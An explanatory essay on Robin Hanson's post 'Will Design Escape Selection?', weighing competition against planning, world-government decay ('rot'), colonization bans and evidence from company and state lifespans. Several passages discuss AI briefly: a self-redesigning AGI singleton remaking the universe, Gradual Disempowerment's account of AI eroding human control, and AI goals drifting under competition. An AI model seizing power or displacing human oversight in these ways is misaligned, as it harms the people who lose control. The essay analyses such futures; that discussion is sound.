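# Robin Hanson's "Will Design Escape Selection?": competition, planning and the long-run future

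## What Hanson's post argues

In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, a short post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson considers whether people can decide together what the long-run future will be like, or whether competition will keep determining it, as he thinks it has for most of history. He allows that planning could win, perhaps for a long time. But he expects the institutions that suppressed competition to decay and bring civilization down with them.

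Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, according to his faculty page, *Robin D. Hanson*. He pioneered prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which computer copies of human brains do the work.

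Available copies of the post are undated, but it most likely appeared between December 2021 and early 2023. In it, Hanson mentions his predictions about "abstract values", which seems to refer to his post *On Evolved Values*. Guive Assadi dates that earlier post to 5 December 2021 in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on competition and the long-run future. The later limit is less certain. The web address has the form of the blog's older posts, and the *Overcoming Bias* entry in the blog directory ooh.directory shows no posts from February to May 2023, a gap that may mark a move to new addresses.

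Hanson uses "selection" to mean the process by which variants that survive, grow or get copied more come to make up more of the world, whether or not anyone chose that. On a street of restaurants, the places that lose money close and the ones that fill their tables open second branches. After twenty years people there eat differently, though nobody planned it. Design means people or institutions choosing an outcome together and arranging the world to produce it, as when the town council votes to close the street to cars and puts up bollards. A unit of selection is the kind of thing that competes and that others copy or drop. The unit is the firm when a chain drives out the independent restaurants, and the recipe when a noodle dish spreads from kitchen to kitchen while the owners come and go.

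The other two terms come from writing about the future. A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which could be a government, an AI or a binding set of shared rules. An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. An accountant's em would fill in a tax return the way she does, and her firm could run a thousand copies of it in the week before the deadline.

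Selection and design overlap because people often set up competitions on purpose. Assadi separates the two by how the competition arose. On this view, businesses that compete for customers under rules somebody chose for a purpose still belong to a chosen future, while competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions does not. Hanson's post makes most sense when read the same way. He doubts that planners can keep competition within chosen limits for very long. He does not object to planning itself, which firms and nations do all the time while they compete.

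### The argument, step by step

Hanson writes in continuous prose, but his reasoning comes apart into five claims:

1. Competition and selection best explain the broad trends of history, although plans have changed many of the details.
2. People nonetheless think of the future, and hopeful futures above all, in terms of design.
3. It is hard in practice to coordinate well enough to overturn the outcomes of competition.
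4. The complex structures that people would build for this purpose rot, meaning that they grow more tangled, rigid and fragile with age.
5. A world government strong enough to manage competition would probably prevent interstellar colonization, and as it rotted it would eventually drag civilization down.

The first claim covers organisms, species, cultures, nations, empires, towns, firms and political factions. Hanson asserts it without working through a case and relies on his other work on competitive futures. Even if it is true, it does not settle much about the future by itself. Nobody in the past had the means to govern a planet, and Assadi notes that this limits how far one can extrapolate from humanity's failure to choose its past. The argument therefore also depends on claims 3 and 4, which are supposed to explain why better means of coordination would not permanently change the result.

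Claim 2 describes the attitude Hanson is arguing against, rather than giving a reason to believe the other claims. He illustrates it with H. G. Wells. In *The Time Machine*, selection produces a dystopia in which humanity has split into two degenerate species, while in the utopia of *Things to Come*, conscious planning replaces destructive competition. Hanson sees the same habit in futurists' pictures of planned cities and wise, cooperative institutions. He also sees it in how people now talk about government, as good people coordinating to choose how everyone should live while rivalry between parties, cities or nations disappears.

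Hanson says that hopeful futures tend to be designed ones. Two works by one novelist cannot establish that general pattern, but famous dystopias of design, such as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, do not contradict it, because the claim allows for horrible designed futures.

### Foragers, farmers and the taste for design

Hanson thinks people favour design, even though selection explains history so well, because they have become rich. In his account, foragers did not openly compete with one another. They made important decisions by consensus and appealed to the good of the whole community. Farming then forced people to accept more competition, and they never grew comfortable with it. Hanson has argued elsewhere that ten thousand years was too short a time for people to adapt fully to farming life, so the older inclinations survived, and wealth let people act on them again. He thinks this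 return to forager attitudes helps to explain modern trends in slavery, democracy, religion, fertility, leisure and war, among others, and he counts the fondness for global governance as another example.

In a later post, *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson adds health and peace to wealth, and says that weak selection pressure on cultures has allowed the drift. His explanation therefore relies on selection too, because people can believe that competition is over when they currently suffer little for believing it.

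Hanson says that foragers did not *overtly* compete with each other. A commenter under the original post objected that there are no written records, and that what evidence exists is weak and points the other way, citing hunter-gatherer societies at first contact with outsiders and cooperating social animals. The objection is fair in that Hanson offers no evidence in the post, but it may not contradict his claim. In another post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he places foragers' coordination within each band, so his view is compatible with fighting between bands and with quiet jockeying for position inside one. Evidence of open rivalry among members of the same band would be a stronger objection.

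Even if the commenter is right and Hanson is wrong about foragers altogether, claims 1, 3, 4 and 5 are unaffected. The forager story explains why people believe in design, but a belief can be true even if people hold it for bad reasons. At most, the story gives a reason not to treat the popularity of the design vision as evidence for it. It could even count against Hanson's preferred future, since a species with a deep liking for consensus is more likely to build the world government he worries about.

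### Why the planners would keep everyone at home

Hanson says little in support of claim 3 except that such coordination is hard. For claim 4, he points to earlier writing on rot, whose examples include old software that becomes too tangled to change. The link between world government and space colonization in claim 5 is the least obvious part, and Hanson explains it in only half a sentence, saying that colonization strongly threatens a government's ability to prevent competition.

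Hanson gives the longer version of this argument in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. He supposes that within a few centuries a strong world government manages markets, population growth and changes in people's values. A self-governing colony around another star could drop any of those rules. Its population could explode, its values could drift, and its industries could outcompete those back home. Its independence would also lower the standing of whoever runs the central government.

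The authorities could try to control the colony closely, but distance makes this very hard. A colony 25 light years away waits at least 50 years for the answer to a question, and a government that let distant colonists take part as equals would have to make decisions just as slowly. If even one group of descendants escapes control and keeps expanding, that can undo every success elsewhere. This makes it tempting to forbid settlement beyond some manageable distance.

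This is a persuasive account of the motive for a ban, provided that colonies really are hard to control. A government that could send out settlers or machines certain to keep its rules would have much less reason for one. Hanson's point about single failures also raises doubt about whether the ban would last. One commenter on that post noted that thousands of people a year get out of North Korea, and asked what sort of tyranny could reduce that to zero forever. Starships are presumably harder to hide than people crossing a border, so the comparison may make escape look easier than it would be, but the ban would still have to work every time.

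### A conditional conclusion and three futures

Hanson argues that if humanity succeeds in creating world governance strong enough to manage competition, then colonization probably stops and rot sets in. He never says that humanity cannot succeed, and in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* he calls much stronger global governance a likely outcome over the coming centuries. He also speculates there that, if aliens are behind some UFO sightings, their governments have blocked expansion for millions of years. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously must think that rot can be very slow, or that some governments can hold it off.

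*On Evolved Values* has the same structure. Hanson predicts there that evolution will eventually produce descendants who directly value having more descendants. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution, or slow it to a crawl, under a strong civilization-wide government. He rejects this because he fears it would lead to a slowly rotting civilization that clings to its old values and loses influence, at least relative to what it might have had. He is judging whether escape is worth having, which presupposes that some kind of escape is possible.

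So the post contains three futures, and Hanson treats them very unequally.

In one of Hanson's scenarios, a world government suppresses competition, keeps its people near home and decays. He does not say whether civilization then ends or the government collapses and competition restarts among the survivors. The difference matters because, in the second case, design would only have interrupted selection.

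In another scenario, competition continues and humanity's descendants may become what Hanson calls grabby aliens, civilizations that expand through space and visibly change what they occupy. He estimates that they would meet other such civilizations in roughly a billion years. He clearly prefers this outcome, although he knows that readers often find his competitive futures dystopian. Hanson considers the harms of suppressing competition more carefully than the harms of leaving it alone. A commenter raised the obvious danger that rivalry between nation-states often means war, and that a country with doomsday weapons could blackmail the whole world, at which point design starts to look attractive. Hanson's argument depends on competition being survivable as well as productive, which he does not address in the post.

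The remaining future is the one Hanson says he meets most often among long-term futurists. In it, a single artificial general intelligence, with no internal conflicts, grows in power and wisdom by reflecting on itself and redesigning itself. It becomes all-powerful and immortal, and remakes the universe to suit its values. Competition no longer matters because no competitors remain. Hanson says in a parenthesis that he is sceptical of this vision, but gives no separate argument against it. He does not extend claim 4 to such an AI, although it would also be a complex structure, and what happens to legal codes and ministries may not happen to a mind that can rewrite itself. This is a serious gap, since the case for a singleton of this sort is the most direct challenge to his view. Hanson uses "singleton" for the AI alone, while in Bostrom's broader sense the world government of the decaying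 future would be one too.

Hanson ends the post with three questions about a future in which competition continues. What will the key units of selection be? How will those units coordinate internally, to the extent they do, without their coordination mechanisms rotting? How can people now promote the best versions of such units?

The second of these questions shows that rot is a problem for Hanson's preferred future too. Any unit large enough to settle a star system needs ways to hold itself together, and these may decay as a world government's would. Competition doesn't cure rot within a unit, but it allows rivals to take over from a unit that has rotted, whereas a world government has no rivals. Answering the third question would take something close to design, because picking out the better kinds of competitor in advance and helping them is a form of planning, even if selection decides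 what happens after that.

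## Whether competition will decide what the future is like

Hanson bases his forecast on the past. If competition explains the broad trends of history, there is some reason to expect it to explain future trends too. But selection works only under certain conditions and can take a very long time, so the forecast depends on whether those conditions will last.

### What selection needs

Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, lists three conditions for selection. Things must vary, they must pass on their characteristics, and those characteristics must affect how well they survive and spread. Culture can meet these conditions, as genes do. For example, hunters in one community use arrows of different lengths, those using certain lengths catch more game, and other hunters copy them. The copying need not be exact, because a hunter who averages the arrows of the three best hunters still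 inherits something from them without reproducing any one hunter's arrow.

Selection also takes time. Suppose one in a million members of a population carry a new variant, and their numbers grow 1% faster per generation than everyone else's. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.01. That ratio starts at about one to a million, so it reaches one to one after ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) generations, or about 1,390. After 1,000 generations the variant still makes up only 2% of the population, but it reaches 99% about 460 generations after it passes half.

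For people, at 25 years per generation, this comes to roughly 35,000 years, almost three times as long as people have farmed. A business practice that firms copy from each other once a year would take 1,400 years. A program that copies itself every hour would take two months.

Larger advantages work much faster. Vallinder reports Rodney Stark's estimates that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and 34 million in AD 350, which is growth of about 40% a decade. Stark argues that norms of care helped Christians survive two great plagues at higher rates than other Romans. They also had more children and banned the killing of newborn girls. Presumably few of them adopted these norms to outgrow their neighbours.

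Some practices spread for reasons other than competitive success, though. People tend to copy whatever is most common and whoever has prestige, which is why celebrities can sell products they know nothing about. Chance can also wipe out a useful variant in a small population. So for a universal practice to support Hanson's first claim, it must have helped the people or groups who had it displace others.

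### The spread of farming

Farming passes this test fairly well. In Assadi's account, farming yielded more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers lived in larger groups. When growing populations brought farmers and foragers into conflict over land, the farmers usually won. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, according to work by Lambert and Larsen that Assadi cites. Farming still spread because competition for territory rewarded food per acre rather than food per person, so a large, poorly fed group could push out a small, healthy one. Assadi concludes that most people would probably not have chosen farming if humanity had been able to decide. Jared Diamond called the change humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no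 one chose it.

Competition between groups may not fully explain the shift to farming. Assadi presents it as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, and individual foragers may have had good reasons to plant one more plot in a lean year. But such small choices could add up to a world of farmers that nobody chose. People's values changed too. Vallinder cites Ian Morris's argument that farming societies came to accept more hierarchy because it suited large-scale cooperation and longer plans.

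The evidence from competition between states is harder to interpret. Walter Scheidel argues that the Industrial Revolution happened in Europe rather than China in large part because no empire reunited Europe after Rome, which left several states of similar strength to compete. Joel Mokyr adds that European rulers competed for skilled people, and that thinkers who got into trouble with one government could often work under another. Yet Mokyr's explanation also depends on what Europeans shared, including Latin, the Church and a network of scholars who wrote to each other. Competition seems to have been productive there partly because the competitors shared a culture.

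### What Hanson predicts from selection

*Will Design Escape Selection?* names several works in which Hanson applies selection to the future. They rest on quite different assumptions.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star. They land, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars, and whoever arrives first at a place keeps it. Colonization strategies compete, and they differ in how long colonists stay, how many seeds they launch, how fast they send them and how well they protect them. Let R be the resources a colony has for seeds at launch, C the resources each seed requires, and A the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then has G = R / (C × A) surviving offspring. If seeds fly a distance x and each generation lasts a time T, selection at the frontier favors the strategy with the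 highest speed x/T among those with G of at least 1.

If colonies at the frontier had more than one surviving offspring each, some could launch their seeds a little sooner or aim them a little further. They would leave fewer descendants, but those descendants would be ahead of everyone else's and would eventually make up the frontier. Speed therefore rises until each colony has on average one surviving offspring, however many seeds it launches. Few colonists stay behind, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. The model predicts a fast-moving edge with large quiet regions behind it, where many resources remain unused.

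Hanson assumes that colonies are independent, that their values differ or can change, that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, and that selection has run for long enough. The last assumption is easy to doubt. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations, whereas long-range colonization involves only a few. A 1% advantage does almost nothing in a hundred generations, so selection might never produce the frontier behaviour that Hanson describes. Coordination could also prevent it. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that what the colonists are like will depend on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

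In *The Age of Em*, the competitors are ems and the firms that run them. Assadi, who cites the book, suggests that uncontrolled competition might favour digital minds that are better at their jobs. These minds could be more focused, enjoy work more or be more afraid of doing it badly. Time is much less of a problem here, since an employer can copy a good worker at once. If the better variant doubled its numbers relative to the rest at each round of copying, it would go from one in a million to about half the workforce in twenty rounds. The minds that run the economy could then want things that almost nobody wanted before. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might even stop being conscious, if consciousness didn't help them compete economically.

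The grabby aliens model deals with whole civilizations. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use it in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* to explain why humanity appeared so early. If advanced life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared on a planet grows with the nth power of the time available. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce it. Most advanced life should therefore appear much later than humanity did, unless something rules out long-lived planets. Hanson and his colleagues propose that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50% of its volume, and that each will eventually hold between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies.

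Selection plays a smaller part in this model than in Hanson's other work. Civilizations that expand end up with almost all the space, but the model assumes that they all expand at the same speed and does not describe what goes on inside them. An empire under a single ruler could be grabby too. So the model supports the idea that expanding civilizations come to dominate, but it does not show that competition continues among them.

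In his 2018 post *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson argues that selection among nations, firms, religions and other cultural units favours those that can plan far ahead. Predators plan part of a chase ahead, farmers a year ahead, and modern organizations a few years ahead. If competition continues, units that care about the distant future and plan well for it should eventually dominate. Hanson thinks this would be very good, because neglect of the long run now puts so much at risk.

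Vallinder finds these examples rather few to extrapolate from. There is better evidence that patience is an advantage, since it correlates strongly with income per head and productivity. Still, waiting is easier for rich people, so some of the correlation may come from wealth making people patient. Hanson himself describes an obstacle to long-term planning. People who propose fifty-year plans can have long, comfortable careers before anyone finds out that the plans were wrong, so failure doesn't threaten their careers as it does for people who propose five-year plans.

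His other prediction, that descendants will knowingly value having more descendants, applies to both biological and artificial minds. In *On Evolved Values* he says this would hold even under a world government that decided who may reproduce, because selection would then favour those good at influencing it. He later softened the prediction. *More On Evolved Values* compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression and win allies. Since different coalitions need different values to unite around, minds could pursue descendants while professing other aims. Hanson now expects evolved values to be closer to present human ones than he had thought.

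### Competition inside plans

A commenter under Hanson's original post objected that selection is part of design, so design can hardly replace it. In a developing brain, for example, connections compete and many die off. Engineers likewise write code and throw away whatever fails the tests.

This is true of much design, but not all. Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) gives the example of finding the largest value of 2 + x − x². One could try many values of x and keep the best, but it is easier to set the derivative, 1 − 2x, equal to zero and get x = ½.

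The better reply is that engineers write their own tests, so Assadi counts their kind of competition as part of a chosen future. Hanson's doubt about whether planners can keep competition within chosen limits remains, even if they use selection as a tool all the time. But the commenter's point makes it less likely that a planned world would be static, since its planners could run their own competitions.

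### Costly habits that survive

Modern societies keep many practices that seem to hurt them in competition, which is a bigger problem for Hanson. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. Some constitutions and many features of world religions have also lasted without any obvious competitive advantage. Tomasik calls the present an "age of spandrels", meaning by-products that selection did not favour for their own sake. Much of today's art, music and social life seems to have little to do with who survives.

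Part of the answer is that selection is slow. If a country's rules lower its annual growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point, its economy will take about 700 years to become half as large as it would otherwise have been.

Assadi also gives reasons to think that selection is only temporarily weak. People now live far above subsistence, but if fixed resources limit total wealth, incomes per person must eventually stop growing. Population growth could then push incomes back down until few people can afford costly habits. Technology also now changes too fast for any practice to stay advantageous long enough to spread worldwide. If change slowed, selection would have time to spread the most advantageous practices.

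These are reasonable arguments, but they depend on things that have not happened yet. The population argument only works if some groups keep having many children. Vallinder reports that Eric Kaufmann named the Amish, Haredi Jews and several other religious groups as candidates, but a later assessment found that growth may be slowing in some of them. If important inventions keep arriving, the most useful practice also keeps changing, and selection has to start again.

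Recent work on AI describes how fast change could instead strengthen competition. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that existing trends and incentives could erode human influence over the main systems of society, even without a hostile AI or a single breakthrough. Competition might contribute to this. A company that lets AI set its prices may outsell one that waits for a manager to approve them, and a state could face similar pressure to let AI make decisions in its army. Keeping humans in control would then be a disadvantage, and human control could disappear while technology was still changing quickly.

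But this is a scenario, not yet evidence that selection has taken over. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues also think that research, regulation and international coordination could prevent this outcome, so their argument does not show that competition must decide the future.

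### Patient competitors with other goals

Even if competition continues for a very long time, it may not determine what the winners want. Paul Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that selection does not particularly favour selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend them as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. A sensible altruist would not spend everything on happiness today and let a selfish rival expand unopposed. The two would behave alike for as long as competition lasted, so selection would not favour either goal over the other.

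History looks different, Christiano says, partly because animals and organizations rarely expand as a means to some distant end, so those that like expansion for its own sake do better. People also cannot pass on their values reliably. Children disagree with their parents, and a charitable foundation slowly takes on the values of the staff it can hire. Machines that planned far ahead and passed on their goals exactly would remove these obstacles. Selection would then favour patience above all, as it does among investors, where the patient earn more and end up with most of the money. Christiano thinks people's wishes for the far future are mostly altruistic, so he expects altruism to gain influence.

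Carl Shulman made a similar argument about space colonization in 2012. A civilization that wants to create happy lives can send out probes about as fast as one that only wants to spread, with an instruction to start building those lives once the most distant reachable galaxies are occupied. If the instruction slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after traveling ten billion light-years. Cosmic expansion limits how many galaxies anyone can ever reach, so such a small handicap would not have time to matter.

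Tomasik accepts that this reasoning may keep altruism from disappearing entirely, but doubts that it would help altruism much beyond that. Corporations and rich people already plan strategically, and he does not see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone take power from them. Egoists who expected to live for billions of years would be patient too. He also expects much of today's altruism to disappear, because the emotions behind it are by-products that competition could eliminate.

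The argument also needs goals to stay fixed, and Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks this is hard. In a large society of interacting machines, the goals may not be stored in any one place where someone could protect them. Software is easier to alter than a brain. Competitors rushing to improve themselves may also take less care to give each new version the same goals as the previous one. Tomasik quotes Hanson's view that competition would shift the values of AIs even if their builders had insulated those values from change.

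A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that minds with stable values might be too inefficient to survive among messier rivals. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, though he thought it more likely than not that people would handle the problem.

Patient altruists must also get a chance to use what they have saved. Shulman's civilization can turn to happy lives when there is nowhere left to expand, but only if holding its territory takes few resources. If its neighbours keep arming, it has to keep up, and the resources meant for happy lives go into defence.

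## Whether a government strong enough to stop competition would decay

A world government would end this kind of arms race, since it would have no neighbours to arm against. Hanson doubts that it could suppress competition permanently, mainly because of what he calls rot. He set out the idea in two 2021 posts, *What Makes Stuff Rot?* and *Will World Government Rot?*, and regards rot as a drawback of global governance that earlier writers had overlooked.

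### How rot works

Hanson, who spent nine years as a software engineer, thinks software is the example of rot that people understand best. In *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he starts from modularity, which means building a system out of parts that people can change separately. A carmaker, for example, can redesign the windshield without touching the brakes. Large programs have separate parts too, but as customers ask for new features and the hardware changes, programmers have to make matching changes in several parts at once. After that, anyone who changes one of those parts must also change the others. Each such link makes the next change harder, so people change the program less and less, until someone throws it away and writes a new one.

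A system can decay in this way even if none of its parts wear out. A computer can store a program perfectly for a century, and the program will still be hard to adapt. Rules can also become hard to change because they depend on each other. If an employer's rule on travel expenses has to match its rule on pay, nobody can safely change either one alone. A government that managed markets and population growth for the whole planet would have many more rules to keep consistent.

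Callard asked why programmers don't just make changes that create no new links. Hanson replied that he had no good answer, but that anyone who writes a lot of software sees the links build up. His claim is therefore a generalization from experience. Without knowing why the links build up, it is hard to tell how fast they would do so in a world government, or how much effort would prevent it. Programmers can slow the buildup by refactoring, which means simplifying a program's overall structure while keeping most of the code, but Hanson says this works less well when they repeat it.

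Fresher rivals usually replace rotten systems. A firm stuck in its procedures loses customers to a younger one, and the customers may hardly notice. A whole field can therefore keep improving while each competitor in it rises and falls. A world government has no outside rival, so the pressure to improve must come mainly from within. Hanson argues in *What Makes Stuff Rot?* that if such a government also represses dissent, it may last a very long time even when badly decayed.

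### Software, law and industry

Even software does not always rot. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, whom Hanson quotes in *Why Does Software Rot?*, pointed to Linux, an operating system that began on 1980s-style personal computers and now runs much of the internet. Programmers have patched it constantly, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was. Hanson answered that people can add or change a system's content without disturbing the rest of it, but not its architecture. He thinks Linux has lasted because its architecture suits a stable problem, and that people have to start again when a new problem needs a different architecture.

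This reply is plausible, but if a system can last when its core suits a problem that doesn't change, so might a government with a simple, permanent task such as preventing war. We would also need a way to tell in advance which architectures are suitable. Otherwise, we could explain any system's survival or failure afterward by saying it was well or badly matched to its problem.

Hanson gives no figures for his claim that legal systems grow more complex and resistant to change, and his main example is a successful reform. The Roman emperor Justinian had the empire's law restructured and simplified, Napoleon later adapted the result, and European conquests spread it around the world. Competition helped it spread, but Justinian was reforming his own system, and a world government could presumably do the same at least once.

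Hanson cites research suggesting that innovation in an industry falls when very few firms dominate it. But the two studies he names both concern an "inverted U", the idea that innovation peaks at a middle level of competition. Slow innovation is also different from decay, because a monopolist's product can stay just as good for decades. Nuclear power is a better example of decay, since Hanson says strong regulation greatly raised its costs. But those costs may reflect public fear of accidents as well as tangled rules.

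### The death rate of companies

Deaths are easier to count than tangled rules. Hanson explains in *More Than Death, Fear Decay* (2018) that a system can die without decaying. Its chance of dying may then stay the same from year to year, whereas a decaying system becomes more likely to die as it ages.

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied how a company's chance of dying changes with age, using data on more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them. One hypothesis they considered was that companies accumulate rules and stale relationships as they age and become less able to adapt, which is close to Hanson's account of rot. But they found that the death rate was roughly the same at every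 age. About half of any group of companies disappeared within a decade, whatever their industry.

Hanson cites this study and accepts that firms' death rate does not seem to depend on their age. He still concludes that firms rot, because older firms grow more slowly. Slower growth is weak evidence of rot on its own, since a supermarket chain with a shop in every town can't keep doubling in size, however well its managers run it.

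The study is less damaging to Hanson than it first appears, though. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation caused only 8%, and a buyer may want a company because it is doing well. Companies also differ in strength, which can hide the effects of age. Suppose half of a group have a 20% chance of dying each year, the other half have a 5% chance, and none weaken over time. The group's death rate falls from 12.5% to about 5.5% after 20 years, because nearly all the survivors are from the stronger half. So if the death rate in a mixed group stays flat, individual companies may be getting weaker.

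Some companies last far longer than these figures suggest. With a constant 10% chance of dying each year, about one company in 38,000 would survive 100 years, and probably none of 100 million would survive 200. Yet Daepp and colleagues note that several companies in Japan and Europe have survived for hundreds of years. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, founded in AD 578, lasted until 2006.

### Old states and empires

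States are closer to what Hanson has in mind, and the evidence on them favours him more. In December 2023 he added a new study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), to the end of *Will World Government Rot?* The study examined the lifespans of premodern states with methods used to study human deaths. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. This pattern appears in both databases used, one of 324 states and the other of 291 polities, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). An earlier study of 42 ancient empires had found a constant risk.

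Rot would explain why the risk rises at first, but decay that never stops doesn't easily explain why it then levels off. In people, the risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. An 800-year-old state seems to have been in no more danger than a 200-year-old one, and Scheffer and colleagues say this allowed some states to last for millennia. As with companies, the risk could also level off because the sturdiest states are the ones that reach old age.

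What counts as the end of a state also matters. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) explains that the dates in the larger database mark significant changes in a state's form, function or sovereignty. Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending, as can a coup that brings a new dynasty to power in China. Neither necessarily brings down a civilization. Kemp also left out thirty polities whose dates or statehood were unclear, including the Papal States, which lasted more than a thousand years. The study therefore supports the idea that states become more fragile much more strongly than the idea that civilization falls with them.

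Many premodern states also fell to their neighbours, which could not happen to a world government. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (2022) gives some idea of what might happen instead. In its computer model of farming societies, about 30% of states fell to internal crises and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals capable of invading them, and all fell to internal crises. These crises happen when a growing population runs out of positions for its elite, and have little to do with tangled rules. A world government that controlled population growth, as Hanson imagines, might avoid this problem.

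Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose a mechanism more like Hanson's. They fit the same curve to fourteen empires, using the equation

dx/dt = r x (1 − e^(αt))

Here x is an empire's territory, t is the time since its peak (negative before the peak), r sets how fast it expands, and α is the rate at which the burden of running it grows. The empire grows until its peak, when the burden overtakes the gains from expansion, and then shrinks. In the best fit for Britain, the burden grows by about 7% a year. The overseas Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, from roughly 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

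The curve fits well, but the equation makes the burden grow with time whatever anyone does, so every empire in the model has to decline. All fourteen real empires had also declined, so the fit cannot show whether some empires would avoid decline. One of the fourteen, Nazi Germany, fell because foreign armies invaded it. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some sudden losses as probable quirks of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822. Much of that loss was real, because Brazil became independent in 1822. If one curve fits slow decay, secession and military defeat equally well, it does little to distinguish them.

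### Risk over very long periods

A world government could collapse even if it did not decay. For example, if its chance of collapse were 1 in 1,000 every year, however old it was, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk no higher than ln(2) / 1,000,000, or about 7 in 10 million.

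Rot makes long survival much harder still. Suppose the risk of the government ending starts at 1 in 10 million a year. If the risk stayed there, the government would have an even chance of lasting about 7 million years. If the risk doubled every 10,000 years, that figure would fall to about 89,000 years.

If the risk of collapse instead started at 1 in 1,000 a year and halved every century, the government would have about an 87% chance of never collapsing. The studies of companies and states found no decline in risk anything like this, but they didn't cover any government without rivals. Even if the government did collapse, competition might not return for good, because the survivors might build another world government.

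### Keeping everyone near home

Hanson expects a world government to forbid interstellar colonization, because distant colonies could escape its rules and eventually compete with it. The risk of decay makes such a ban more dangerous, because an independent colony could carry on if the government at home decayed, and might even replace it. If everyone lived under one government, there would be no healthier society elsewhere to do this.

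But as the government grew more rigid and fragile, it would presumably also get worse at stopping launches. If it decayed within a few centuries, its ban would only delay colonization. The harm would be permanent only if the government stayed good at policing while it got worse at other things, or if its decay ruined people's ability to build starships. Hanson allows for long-lasting repression, but he gives no reason to expect it to survive millions of years of decay.

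A commenter on *Will Design Escape Selection?* didn't see why a world government would want to stop competition. They thought a government that stopped it would collapse and others would replace it, until eventually one at least allowed colonization.

The commenter is right that a world government doesn't have to suppress all competition. It could let its provinces try different school systems and copy the best one. But provinces that compete under its rules can't replace the body that makes the rules. Voters might be able to replace its leaders, though the new leaders would inherit the same tangled laws and agencies. Colonies are a bigger threat than provinces, because the government can step in when a province goes too far.

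The idea that better governments would replace those that collapse relies on selection among successive world governments. That requires people to survive each collapse with enough knowledge and resources to form a new government, which is far from certain if the old one had controlled the whole world.

### What kind of system it would be

Life on Earth has accumulated innovations over billions of years, and open industries keep improving while firms come and go. Hanson therefore asks whether global governance is more like a biosphere or an open industry, or more like a single organism, firm or legal code, but he leaves the question open. When Callard remarked that the biosphere's decay hadn't come yet, Hanson agreed that the thing to worry about was whether it was coming.

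One important difference is whether parts can fail separately. Other species can replace one that dies out, but when a bad law binds the whole world, nobody lives outside it to show that another law works better. A reader of *Will World Government Rot?* therefore suggested a central body that would respond to planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to smaller units. Hanson asks in the post whether keeping global governance simple and modular would be enough.

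That might be enough for a government whose only job was to prevent nuclear war. A government that tried to control competition in general would have a harder time. Population growth affects markets, and both affect what people value, so rules about one would probably need matching rules about the others. The governments most able to end selection may therefore also be the most likely to decay.

Hanson does recognize one exception among complex systems that keep adapting. Some generalist species, which live in varied environments, seem to have kept their ability to adapt for eons. He argues in *More Than Death, Fear Decay* that if evolution had produced a way to prevent rot with little sacrifice, individual animals would presumably use it too, but they age. He thinks it more likely that these species have continually sacrificed a lot to avoid rot, and that those which stopped doing so died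 out.

A world government could do similar work, perhaps by rewriting its laws from scratch every fifty years, but it would have no rivals to punish it for putting that work off. Hanson suspects that people who imagine an eternal superintelligence have not thought enough about rot either, although a machine that could check and correct its own copies might be able to prevent it with much less effort.

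### Competent government and cultural drift

In more recent posts, Hanson worries about governments that work too well. He published *Dangers of Competent Governance* by December 2025 and *Beware Competent World Govt* by June 2026. Both concern futarchy, a form of government he invented. People choose measurable goals, and betting markets guide policy. If the goal were longer lives, traders could bet on what life expectancy would be with and without a new sugar tax. The government would adopt the tax if the prices implied that people would live longer with it.

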